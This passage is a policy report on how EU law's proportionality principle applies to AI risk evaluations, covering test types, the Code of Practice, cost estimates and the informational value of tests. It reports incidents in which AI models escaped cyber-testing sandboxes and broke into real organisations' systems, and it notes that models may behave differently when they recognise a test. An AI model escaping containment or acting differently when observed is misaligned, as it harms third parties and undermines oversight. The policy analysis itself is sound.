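# Proportionality in AI risk evaluations: weighing what a test reveals against what it costs the developer

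## What risk evaluations are and why their cost became a legal question

A risk evaluation is a test of whether an AI model could cause or enable serious harm. The developer, the company that builds the model and places it on the market, usually runs the test before release, sometimes with help from outside specialists. Many of these tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do one specific harmful thing, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Others measure what a model tends to do unprompted, or how well its safeguards withstand someone determined to get past them.

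The European Union has gone furthest in describing what such testing should cover. Developers who sign the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025; "the Code") must always assess four risks. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists them as loss of control over the model, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

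A risk evaluation often looks like an ordinary AI benchmark, but the developer lacks the usual incentive to work hard for a high score. A low score is the convenient result, and a half-hearted test is quite likely to produce it.

### Four kinds of test, from cheap to expensive

The Code lists acceptable methods, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Four of them can be roughly ranked by how much effort they take.

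The simplest risk evaluations are question sets. The tester asks the model a few hundred questions, often multiple-choice, on a subject such as the handling of dangerous pathogens, and a script checks the answers against a key. Once the questions exist, a run costs little, so the developer can repeat it at every stage of training. But the test measures only knowledge, and a model that picks the right laboratory procedure out of four options may still be of little use to someone who doesn't understand why their experiment failed.

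The next kind of evaluation is the agent task, in which the tester places the model in a simulated environment, gives it a goal and tools such as a command line, and lets it work through many steps. In a cyber evaluation, the environment might contain a copy of a real program with a flaw that the model has to find and write code to exploit. This is much closer to what an attacker would do, but someone has to build the environment, pay for long runs and keep it sealed from the outside world.

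Test environments have proved hard to seal off. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated cyber-testing environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then acknowledged three incidents of its own. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026), a misconfiguration at Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had left the model Claude with live internet access, and Claude entered the systems of three real organisations.

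Expert red-teaming replaces the fixed task with a human adversary. Specialists such as virologists or professional penetration testers spend days or weeks trying to get dangerous help from the model, changing tactics as they learn what works. They can find problems that nobody thought to write a question about. But these specialists are scarce and expensive, and two good teams may reach different findings.

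The most demanding of the four is the human uplift study, a trial that measures how much a model helps people. In the standard design, researchers recruit participants and divide them at random into two groups. One group attempts a task with the model, the other with ordinary tools such as a search engine. The uplift is the difference between the two success rates:

uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it)

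Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +22 points, so a trial with 200 participants would still leave open whether the model helped at all. Larger groups would narrow the range but cost more. An uplift study is the most direct measure of misuse risk, since it records what people can do with the model that they could not do without it. It is much less useful for measuring the risk that a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes. An agent task may be better for that despite being cheaper, so the effort an evaluation takes is only loosely related to its quality.

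### What the results decide

A developer that signs the Code must say in advance how it will judge the results. Under Measure 4.1, it defines risk tiers in a written framework. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must lie above the level the model has already reached. The developer then compares its findings with these tiers and adds a safety margin. The margin allows for, among other things, the possibility of poor elicitation, meaning that the testers did too little to get the model to show its full ability.

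If the risk is acceptable, the developer may proceed. Otherwise, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to hold the model back, restrict it, or withdraw it if it is already on sale, and to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The Code's examples of safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access to vetted users first. A developer can therefore still release a model after a worrying result, and the practical question will often be which safeguards it needs and for which users.

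The developer also uses the results in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Before the model goes on the market, the developer must explain in this report why it considers the risks acceptable, what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

CSET points to two weaknesses in this arrangement. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, and they have to publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only under limited conditions. Still, fixing the tiers in advance makes it harder for developers to loosen them when a launch date is near. It also makes the arrangement depend heavily on the tests, because a sensible tier is of little use if the test cannot show whether the model has reached it.

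### The duty in EU law

The obligation to evaluate comes from the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the provision, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such risk above a certain amount of training computation. Developers must evaluate these models using standardised methods that reflect "the state of the art", and the evaluation must include documented adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

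The Code is one way of meeting these duties, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* calls it an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. A developer that does not sign must still evaluate its models and, under Article 55, show the Commission that its own approach is adequate. According to CSET, when the Code appeared, Meta had announced that it would not sign, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had voiced support.

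Signing the Code makes it easier for a developer to argue to the regulator that it complies with the Act, but does not guarantee that the regulator will agree. Under Article 55, developers can rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised European standard, which is a separate kind of document, exists. The article attaches the "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators take adherence as proof of compliance, to those standards. CSET therefore overstates the position when it writes that signatories of the Code enjoy this presumption.

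The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can now request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems such as recruitment software, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) states that the dates for general-purpose models did not change.

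The AI Office began to use its powers within weeks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told reporters in Lisbon that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they use outside experts to test their models. The Commission followed up in early November with specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the testing incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). KultureGeek, relaying a Bloomberg report, expected a formal investigation in December 2026 or January 2027 into whether the two companies had sufficiently assessed their models' risks. The Commission's spokesperson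 confirmed only that officials were examining the companies' replies.

Some US states have also adopted rules for developers of the most capable models. A developer that sells in the US and the EU may have to satisfy both sets of rules.

### How much is enough?

It is hard to investigate whether a company has assessed its risks "sufficiently", because the law requires evaluation without saying how much is enough. Article 55 does not specify a number of tests, a minimum of expert hours or a budget. "State of the art" is a standard of quality, so it gives a developer little help in deciding whether a week of agent tasks is enough or whether it needs an uplift study with several hundred participants.

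The Code only partly closes the gap. According to its opening recitals, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. Developers will often have to use state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out. The precautionary principle also applies, particularly where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment. In a dispute, a developer who wants to stop testing early and a regulator who wants more testing could therefore both cite the Code in support.

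The burden of an evaluation is a legal question because proportionality, a binding principle of EU law, limits what a public authority such as the AI Office may demand. A developer is free to test its own model as heavily as it wishes, but when the regulator requires a particular evaluation, the regulator must be able to justify the whole burden on the developer, including money, staff time, delay and interference with the developer's systems. EU courts allow the regulator some discretion where a decision rests on a complex technical assessment that a judge could not easily redo in hindsight. The regulator still needs good reasons, and nobody had worked out what would count as a good reason for requiring an AI evaluation.

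The AI Office consulted the people who build and run the tests through its Network of Evaluators, which brings together research institutions, companies and public bodies. Members joined through workshops on 13 December 2024 and 28 April 2025 (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026), and the Commission says more than 70 organisations attended the first. A series of AI Office workshops on proportionality led to a three-page article in *Science* in February 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. In it, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) set out what the principle could mean for AI testing and conclude that there is not yet a clear, scientifically grounded method for applying it. They warn that without one, regulators fall back on their own value judgements and may protect the public too little or burden developers too much.

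Nine of the article's 22 authors work at the AI Office, which would apply the principle, and two more work at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The others are mostly evaluators and academics, from organisations such as RAND, SaferAI, Apart Research and Johns Hopkins University. One of them, Dan Lahav, declares an equity interest in Irregular, the testing company from the Anthropic incidents, and another, Vasilios Mavroudis, helped to create one of the three cyber evaluations that the article compares. The authors write in a personal capacity, so the article does not bind the Commission. It makes a policy argument with a worked example and reports no experiment. Still, it is a good indication of how people inside the regulator think about the question, and its authors have direct knowledge of what the tests involve.

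Mougan and colleagues base their analysis on the three tests that EU law applies to any measure. To see how they work, suppose a town wants landlords to have their gas boilers checked for leaks.

- **Suitable:** the check has to be capable of finding leaks, which a glance at the outside of the boiler is not.
- **Necessary:** no less burdensome check may do the job equally well, so the town cannot insist on dismantling the boiler if a handheld detector finds the same leaks.
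- **Balanced:** the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit, so the town cannot empty a block of flats for a week to rule out a leak that nobody has reason to suspect.

The benefit of an AI evaluation is its informational value, or how much we learn about the risk from its result. The following sections explain what the burden consists of, then take the three tests in this order.

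## What an evaluation costs a developer

Mougan and colleagues divide the burden a risk evaluation places on a developer into resources and intrusiveness. Resources include the work of designing a test and fitting it into the developer's systems, and the computing power, time and people needed to run it. Intrusiveness is how much the test interferes with the developer's business, infrastructure or users, for instance because evaluators need access to sensitive parts of the model.

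This scheme counts a delayed release only as "time", though delay may well be the largest cost for a company racing its competitors. It also omits the risks of the test itself, such as a model escaping from its test environment.

### Designing the test

Building a harder test can cost more than running it. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who heads the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which the model must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market, where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At that rate, buying 20 flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million.

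One AI company dismissed the problem and told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws by itself. This would be much cheaper for the developer, but the model would be probing software that other people depend on, so the saving would come partly from putting those people at risk.

A developer can spread the cost of designing a test over every model it evaluates, but only while the test remains useful. Once most models score around 95%, the test no longer distinguishes between them, and a test that relies on a secret software flaw loses its value when the vendor repairs the flaw. Cisco, the networking company, said in July 2026 that it had developed a new internal benchmark because it had no better way to measure its own security models. For cyber tests in particular, design looks like a recurring cost rather than a one-off.

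### Running the test

The running cost is a simple product:

running cost = number of tasks × attempts per task × cost per attempt

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* gives detailed cost figures for well-known benchmarks, from plain question sets to tasks that occupy an agent for a whole day. The EvalEval Coalition, a group working on AI evaluation, published it in April 2026.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
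|---|---|---|
| HELM (2022) | one commercial language model, 42 sets of questions | $85 to $10,926 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | one agent, 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | one agent, general assistant tasks | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | one agent, 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | one agent, 20 research papers to replicate | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | nine models, nine benchmarks, 21,730 runs | about $40,000 |

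In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, which costs about $400 per paper in model fees, or $8,000 in total. Another model then grades the attempts against 8,316 criteria, which costs a further $1,320. In MLE-Bench, the agent trains its own models for 24 hours per competition, so one pass through the benchmark takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, and model fees are extra.

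The ranges for a single benchmark are wide because the cost depends on the model and on the scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps. In one comparison that the Coalition cites, the choice of agent set-up alone changed the cost of identical tasks by a factor of 33. Spending more did not reliably improve results. On a web-navigation benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and solved 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and solved 42%. A later section discusses whether a regulator can learn as much about a danger from a cheaper test.

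Most of these figures cover the cost of a single run, which is weak evidence because agents' results vary from run to run. The Coalition cites results from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, where performance fell from 60% on one run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating every test on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise its cost from $40,000 to $320,000.

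Repeated attempts also matter in a danger test because an attacker can try again. If a model finds a certain software flaw in 5% of its attempts, a single attempt will usually miss it, but the chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

The $320,000 covers nine models, so the average is about $36,000 per model with eight repeats, though an expensive model would cost more. A developer that runs its own model should pay less, because it pays for the computing rather than the retail price.

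Other factors raise the cost. The Coalition calls its figures lower bounds, and they cover benchmarks of general ability, so they exclude the precautions that a cyber or biology test may need. In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results suggesting that modest limits on test-time compute, the computation a model may use while working on a task, understate what models can do in cyber tasks. A developer that wants a sound result may therefore have to let each attempt run much longer.

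### Why the newest models cost more to test

The cost of evaluating the best available models can rise even as AI computing gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined benchmark results with historical prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It found that the price of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year.

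Both can be true because the newest models achieve their results partly by reasoning at much greater length, and the tester pays for every token (a small unit of text that models read and write). In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, if the price of computing falls tenfold but a 1% better result takes a hundred times as much computing, the cost of running the best model still rises tenfold.

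Suppose testing this year's best model costs $1,000. On these trends, a model of the same ability would cost $100 to $200 to test a year later, and the new best model would cost $3,000 to $18,000. These multipliers are uncertain because the frontier sample includes only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, and the software engineering data are so thin that they are consistent with no fall in price. Across all the models in the dataset, the cost of benchmarking stayed flat or rose.

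The running cost is therefore highest for developers at the frontier. A company whose new model only matches last year's best can test it for a fraction of what the leader paid.

In his 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, argued that a capability that is expensive today will soon be cheap, and many more people will then be able to use it. An expensive test of the best current model therefore gives early warning of what will soon be widespread, and a developer that skips the test to save money loses that warning. Cottier roughly estimated the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year", but did not say whether he meant for one developer or the whole field.

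Even so, the sum is small compared with the cost of training. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites Epoch AI's finding that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. At that rate, a run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Spending $5 million a year on computing for evaluations would add up to half a percent of the cost of one $1 billion run. A regulator is therefore unlikely to find that computing costs alone make a test disproportionate for the largest developers.

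### Staff and outside experts

People are often a bigger expense than computing. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the policy organisation The Future Society, estimates the cost of complying with the Act. It puts an outside expert at $3,000 a day and a specialist on the developer's own staff at about €425,000 a year, the highest salary The Future Society found in an Anthropic job advertisement. At that daily rate, four outside experts red-teaming for ten working days would cost $120,000.

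Tests that compare models with people need experts too. RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, compares agents with 71 attempts by human experts, each limited to eight hours. At $3,000 a day, the human attempts would cost up to $213,000, while one pass by an agent costs $140 to $840 in computing. But METR had to collect the human results only once, and other testers can use them.

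Published budgets for human uplift studies are hard to find, but the number of participants gives a rough idea. Take the invented example from the previous section, in which 30% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290 people

The 7.84 comes from the chosen error rates, the terms in brackets measure the natural variation in the two groups, and 0.1 is the uplift. If each of the 580 participants costs $400 for a day's work (again an invented figure), the study costs $232,000 before laboratory space, supervision and design. If the true uplift is only 5 points, with 25% succeeding instead of 20%, the same formula gives about 1,090 people per group, which raises the cost to about $870,000. Because the formula divides by the square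 of the uplift, ruling out an effect half as large costs the developer nearly four times as much.

### Delay and intrusion

Some realistic tests are slow no matter how much the developer spends. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes one in which an agent had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and submit it to Apple's App Store. This took about 45 minutes and $25. The agent then spent ten days checking whether Apple had finished its review, which cost about $975, and the researchers had to intervene five times. The hourly running cost fell from $35 to $3 during the test, but lowering it could not shorten the wait for Apple.

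What delay costs a developer depends on two quantities:

cost of delay = days added to the release date × profit lost per day

Only the days a test adds to the launch schedule count as delay. A two-week test may add none if the developer is still preparing other parts of the launch. A delay also mostly postpones profit, since many customers who would have subscribed in March will subscribe in April. But in a market where a rival can release a better model in the meantime, some of that profit will be lost permanently.

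Suppose a new model would bring in $2 million of extra profit a day, and a test delays its release by two weeks. The delay costs the developer $28 million if all of that profit is lost, or $2.8 million if nine-tenths of it arrives later. Even the lower figure is far more than the cost of computing for most of the benchmarks above. These figures are invented, and a real estimate would need sales forecasts that only the developer has.

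Developers appear to take delay seriously. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, often through a single connection with usage caps that they share with other testers. This is the testers' account, but it suggests that some companies would rather shorten a test than delay a launch.

However, the regulator should not be blamed for the whole delay. Mougan and colleagues suggest considering how far a developer's constraints are "self-inflicted". For example, a company that starts a three-week test one week before a launch date it chose has caused much of the delay itself.

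The cost of intrusion is even harder to estimate. A test may require the developer to expose parts of the model it normally guards closely, or to interrupt a service that customers are using. The visible part of the cost is staff time. The Future Society assumed that a developer would assign one and a half full-time employees to support an outside evaluator throughout the work. The rest is mainly a risk to trade secrets and security, which costs nothing unless something leaks but could then cost a great deal. That risk depends largely on how much access outside testers get, which is covered in the later section on who should run the tests.

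### The hazard of the test itself

A cyber evaluation gives a model hacking tools and a reason to use them, and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents showed that the effects can reach real organisations. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August 2026 it had temporarily halted external cyber evaluations.

A serious cyber test now requires safe containment. The developer has to isolate the environment, check the configuration, watch the runs, and be able to stop them and deal with the consequences if something gets out. While external tests are halted, the developer learns nothing from them.

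This cost will probably grow as models improve. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help but don't solve the underlying problem of securely containing something much cleverer than its builders. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so testers cannot simply make the environment safer by making it more artificial.

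Some of the cost is avoidable. A misconfiguration, such as the one in Anthropic's tests, is an ordinary mistake, and a developer has little basis for complaining to a regulator about the burden of preventing it. A regulator that requires a dangerous test should also count damage to outside organisations, even though it is not strictly a burden on the developer, since a cheap test with poor containment may do the most harm to everyone else.

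### An early attempt at a total

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the EU AI Act in December 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. Article 28b was a set of duties in the European Parliament's draft that never became law in that form. The estimate is worth reworking because all its assumptions are visible. It measures a model's scale by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, and its smallest case is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

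The calculation starts with the developer's own evaluations, for which The Future Society assumed five extra full-time staff for three months. Three are operations and legal officers paid €200,000 a year each, which comes to €150,000 for the quarter. The other two are specialists paid about €425,000 a year each, which comes to about €212,500. The total is about €362,500.

The outside evaluation takes one month. Ten days of expert work at $3,000 a day cost about €28,000, support from the developer's staff about €34,000, and the evaluator's other fees €30,000, for a total of about €92,000. The Future Society then added 10% to allow for a one-in-ten chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation, which brings the total to €101,162.

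The remaining €360,000 is for paperwork, with about €330,000 going to a quality management system and €30,000 to technical documentation. Both figures come from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which dealt with high-risk AI systems.

| | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
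| Total | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

(The 1.34% comes out only if the compliance cost is itself added to the investment; without it, the share is 1.36%.)

The share falls sharply because the investment in the larger model is 33 times as high, while the compliance cost is only 1.7 times as high. This follows from the assumptions that each tenfold increase in training computation lengthens the internal evaluation by only a third and that the paperwork does not grow.

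The choice of denominator matters even more. The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, which a developer can use again for later models. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to a California bill on frontier AI, cites an estimate of about $70 million for a single training run at the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The same compliance cost would be about 2% of that amount, rather than 0.07%. Neither percentage is wrong, so an advocate can use whichever one supports their case.

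The Future Society was an advocate and used its result to recommend stricter binding rules than the negotiators were considering. Some of its assumptions were cautious, such as using San Francisco salaries and treating the five staff as an addition to the companies' existing red teams. It was also right to count only the extra cost, because a legal duty adds no burden if the developer would have done the work anyway.

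But the estimate of internal evaluations covers only salaries. It leaves out computing, containment and, most importantly, delay. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, the hypothetical two-week delay above could by itself cost up to 18 times as much as everything The Future Society counted. The estimate is good evidence that a frontier developer can afford to pay evaluators, but it has little bearing on whether the developer can afford the delay.

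### Newer figures

No comparable estimate seems to have been published for the Code or for the recent US state laws, and most of the available figures measure something else.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats two common estimates, that compliance with the AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's cost and that it could reach €400,000 for some types of system. Both estimates are for AI systems under the Act in general, not for evaluating a frontier model. Spending 17% of the cost of a billion-dollar training run on testing would be unreasonable.

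In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that developers of advanced AI models report to it every quarter. Rinehart (2025) recounts in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that the Bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade associations replied that this estimate was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company, which would not have had to report, suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company.

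The disagreement is instructive mainly because it concerned paperwork, which should be much easier to estimate than testing. Rinehart also reports that US government auditors reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018 and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. As an alternative, he had three chatbots play compliance officers. Their answers for the Bureau's rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, which suggests that the hours are hard to estimate but is weak evidence of the true number.

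State laws can add the cost of an annual audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois became the first state to require one, for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework, so the audit is in addition to the evaluations. Overlap between laws should save some money. *SB 53 FAQs*, which favours the California bill, argues that a company already complying with similar bills in New York and Michigan would face a "minimal" extra cost, but gives no amount.

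### The developers' case

Meta's refusal to sign the Code is the best-known objection from a developer. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that go far beyond the AI Act (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). He also predicted that the over-reach would "throttle" the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*).

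Trade associations had been making related complaints for months. According to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, twelve of them told the Commission that the reporting duties in the third draft of the Code were too cumbersome. A joint industry statement published by EuroISPA (2025), the association of European internet providers, warned that legal uncertainty would deter companies from signing and asked for enough time to comply. When the final text appeared, CCIA Europe said in *AI Act* (2025) that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers".

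None of these objections, as quoted, includes a cost estimate, but the best argument behind them is about uncertainty rather than the amount a company would have to spend. *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026), from the US trade association NetChoice, makes this argument most fully. NetChoice told legislators that the audit duty referred to accepted standards that did not exist and to qualified auditors whom nobody had certified. A company could not budget for such a duty or know when it had done enough, yet it faced penalties of up to $3 million, the only sum in the testimony. NetChoice added that spending on compliance takes money away from research, including safety research.

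The argument carries over to evaluations under EU law, where "state of the art" is similarly open-ended. A developer can absorb a known cost of €1 million fairly easily, but it is much harder to plan a launch when a regulator may ask for another month of tests at the end. The point about research also applies more strongly to people than to money, because a frontier developer can raise more capital, but few specialists can design a good biology or cyber test. Documenting old tests for a regulator takes time these specialists could use to build better ones.

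The Code adds no legal burden. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes the official description of it as guidance that helps developers meet existing obligations without "imposing additional burdens". In practice, though, the Code can add to a developer's burden, because a company may interpret a vague duty as requiring little, and detailed guidance makes that interpretation harder to defend.

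Other developers' actions are more persuasive. OpenAI and Mistral signed the Code, so they presumably considered the burden bearable. The technology industry lobbied hard against the audits in Illinois, but Anthropic and OpenAI apparently did not join in, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). However, large companies may accept a burden more readily if it weighs more on their smaller rivals.

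A developer that considers a test disproportionate could strengthen its case by publishing how many staff hours and how much computing the test took, and how many days it delayed the release. Mougan and colleagues ask researchers who design evaluations to document the burden of each one. Those researchers can measure most of it, but they cannot see how long a test delayed a release.

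## What makes an evaluation informative enough to require

The first of the three legal tests is suitability, because an expensive evaluation can still reveal very little. Mougan and colleagues call an evaluation suitable if it contributes "consistently and systematically" to assessing a risk and reaches a minimum level of effectiveness, which they measure by informational value. They do not specify this minimum, and they list it among the main research problems.

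Two models with the same score can pose different risks. A model that is good at finding software flaws is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only vetted security firms can use it. Mougan and colleagues therefore want an evaluation to account for how the developer releases the model and how the model's output could lead to actual harm.

They would judge whether a test reveals enough by how realistic, sensitive, specific and rigorous it is. The regulator would decide case by case, with advice from scientists, how far a test has to meet each criterion.

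### The four criteria

A realistic evaluation reproduces the conditions of real use or a real attack, such as incomplete information and human error. HonestCyberEval, the cheapest of the three cyber evaluations in the *Science* article, does this poorly. The testers plant artificial flaws in a program and show the model which pieces of code contain them, help that no attacker gets. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to real conditions. It uses 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects, and the agent must find the flaw, write an input that triggers it, and repair it.

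Mougan and colleagues describe an older test, *CyberGym* (2025), as highly realistic and say it covers the whole process of discovering and exploiting flaws. This seems too generous, because in CyberGym's main setting the agent gets a written description of a flaw and has to reproduce it, so someone else has already done much of the discovery.

A sensitive evaluation can detect meaningful changes in a model's performance. CyberGym was sensitive when it appeared because the best agents solved only about 20% of its 1,507 tasks, which left plenty of room for better models to score higher. A test is insensitive if nearly everyone passes it or nearly everyone fails. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial in which only nine of the 153 participants achieved the main outcome, so the trial could hardly show whether AI had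 helped them do so.

A specific evaluation is closely tied to the risk in question. CyberGym is specific to the risk that someone uses a model to attack open-source software, but it doesn't measure other kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption. SWE-Bench Pro, in which models fix bugs and add features to existing programs, is much less specific to that risk, since a good programmer is not necessarily a good hacker. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, nevertheless adopted the benchmark partly to "ground AI safety discussions", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. SWE-Bench Pro would be a better choice for the risk that models automate AI research, which involves a lot of ordinary programming.

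Finally, a rigorous evaluation follows sound measurement practice. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) divides rigour into three requirements, which its glossary defines. Internal validity means that the result is accurate within the test itself, external validity means that it is a fair guide to how the model behaves elsewhere, and reproducibility means that other people can obtain the same result. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices from statistics, psychology, biology and other fields that may help testers meet all three. The biology trial is a good example, because the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and judged the samples without knowing who had used AI. SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, turned out to be a poor example, for reasons discussed below.

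Mougan and colleagues use "sensitive" and "specific" differently from statisticians. In statistics, sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test catches, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it correctly clears. A cyber test can be specific in their sense, because it closely resembles a real attack, and still flag many harmless models. It is clearer to use "detection rate" for the share of dangerous models that a test flags and "false-alarm rate" for the share of harmless models that it flags.

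### How a result changes the estimate of risk

Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous in a particular way, and its developer can choose between two tests. Test A detects the danger, if present, 90% of the time, and Test B detects it 60% of the time. Both have a false-alarm rate of 10%. These numbers are illustrative.

If 50 of 1,000 such models are dangerous and 950 are harmless, Test A flags 45 of the dangerous models and 95 of the harmless ones. So 45 of the 140 flagged models, or 32%, are dangerous. Test A clears 860 models, of which 5, or 0.6%, are dangerous.

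Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any starting point. If p is the chance of danger before the test, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

chance of danger after a flag = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

chance of danger after a clear result = p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 10% |
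| Chance of danger before the test | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of danger after a flag | 32% | 24% |
| Chance of danger after a clear result | 0.6% | 2.3% |

The probability that a flagged model is dangerous differs only moderately between the two tests. But a model that Test B has cleared is about four times as likely to be dangerous as one that Test A has cleared. A regulator who wants reassurance before a release should therefore care most about the detection rate.

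Reducing the false-alarm rate does more to make alarms trustworthy. Most of the models that Test A flags are harmless, but if its false-alarm rate were 1%, a flag would raise the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 83%. A test that flags dangerous and harmless models equally often would leave that chance at 5%, however much it cost.

The more reason there is to suspect a model is dangerous, the better the test has to be before a clear result is reassuring. If the chance of danger were 30% before the test, a clear result from Test A would leave it at 4.5%, almost as high as the 5% in the first example before any testing.

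In practice, nobody can look up the detection rate of an AI evaluation. Doctors can try a new blood test on patients known to have the disease, but AI testers have no large collection of models known to be dangerous. They have to estimate the rate from the quality of the test, and the four criteria are useful mainly as a guide to that estimate. A later section discusses how much the difference between the two tests is worth in money.

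### Expensive tests with weak results

The biology trial shows how a careful test can end up with a low detection rate. Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours each working day over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

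The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

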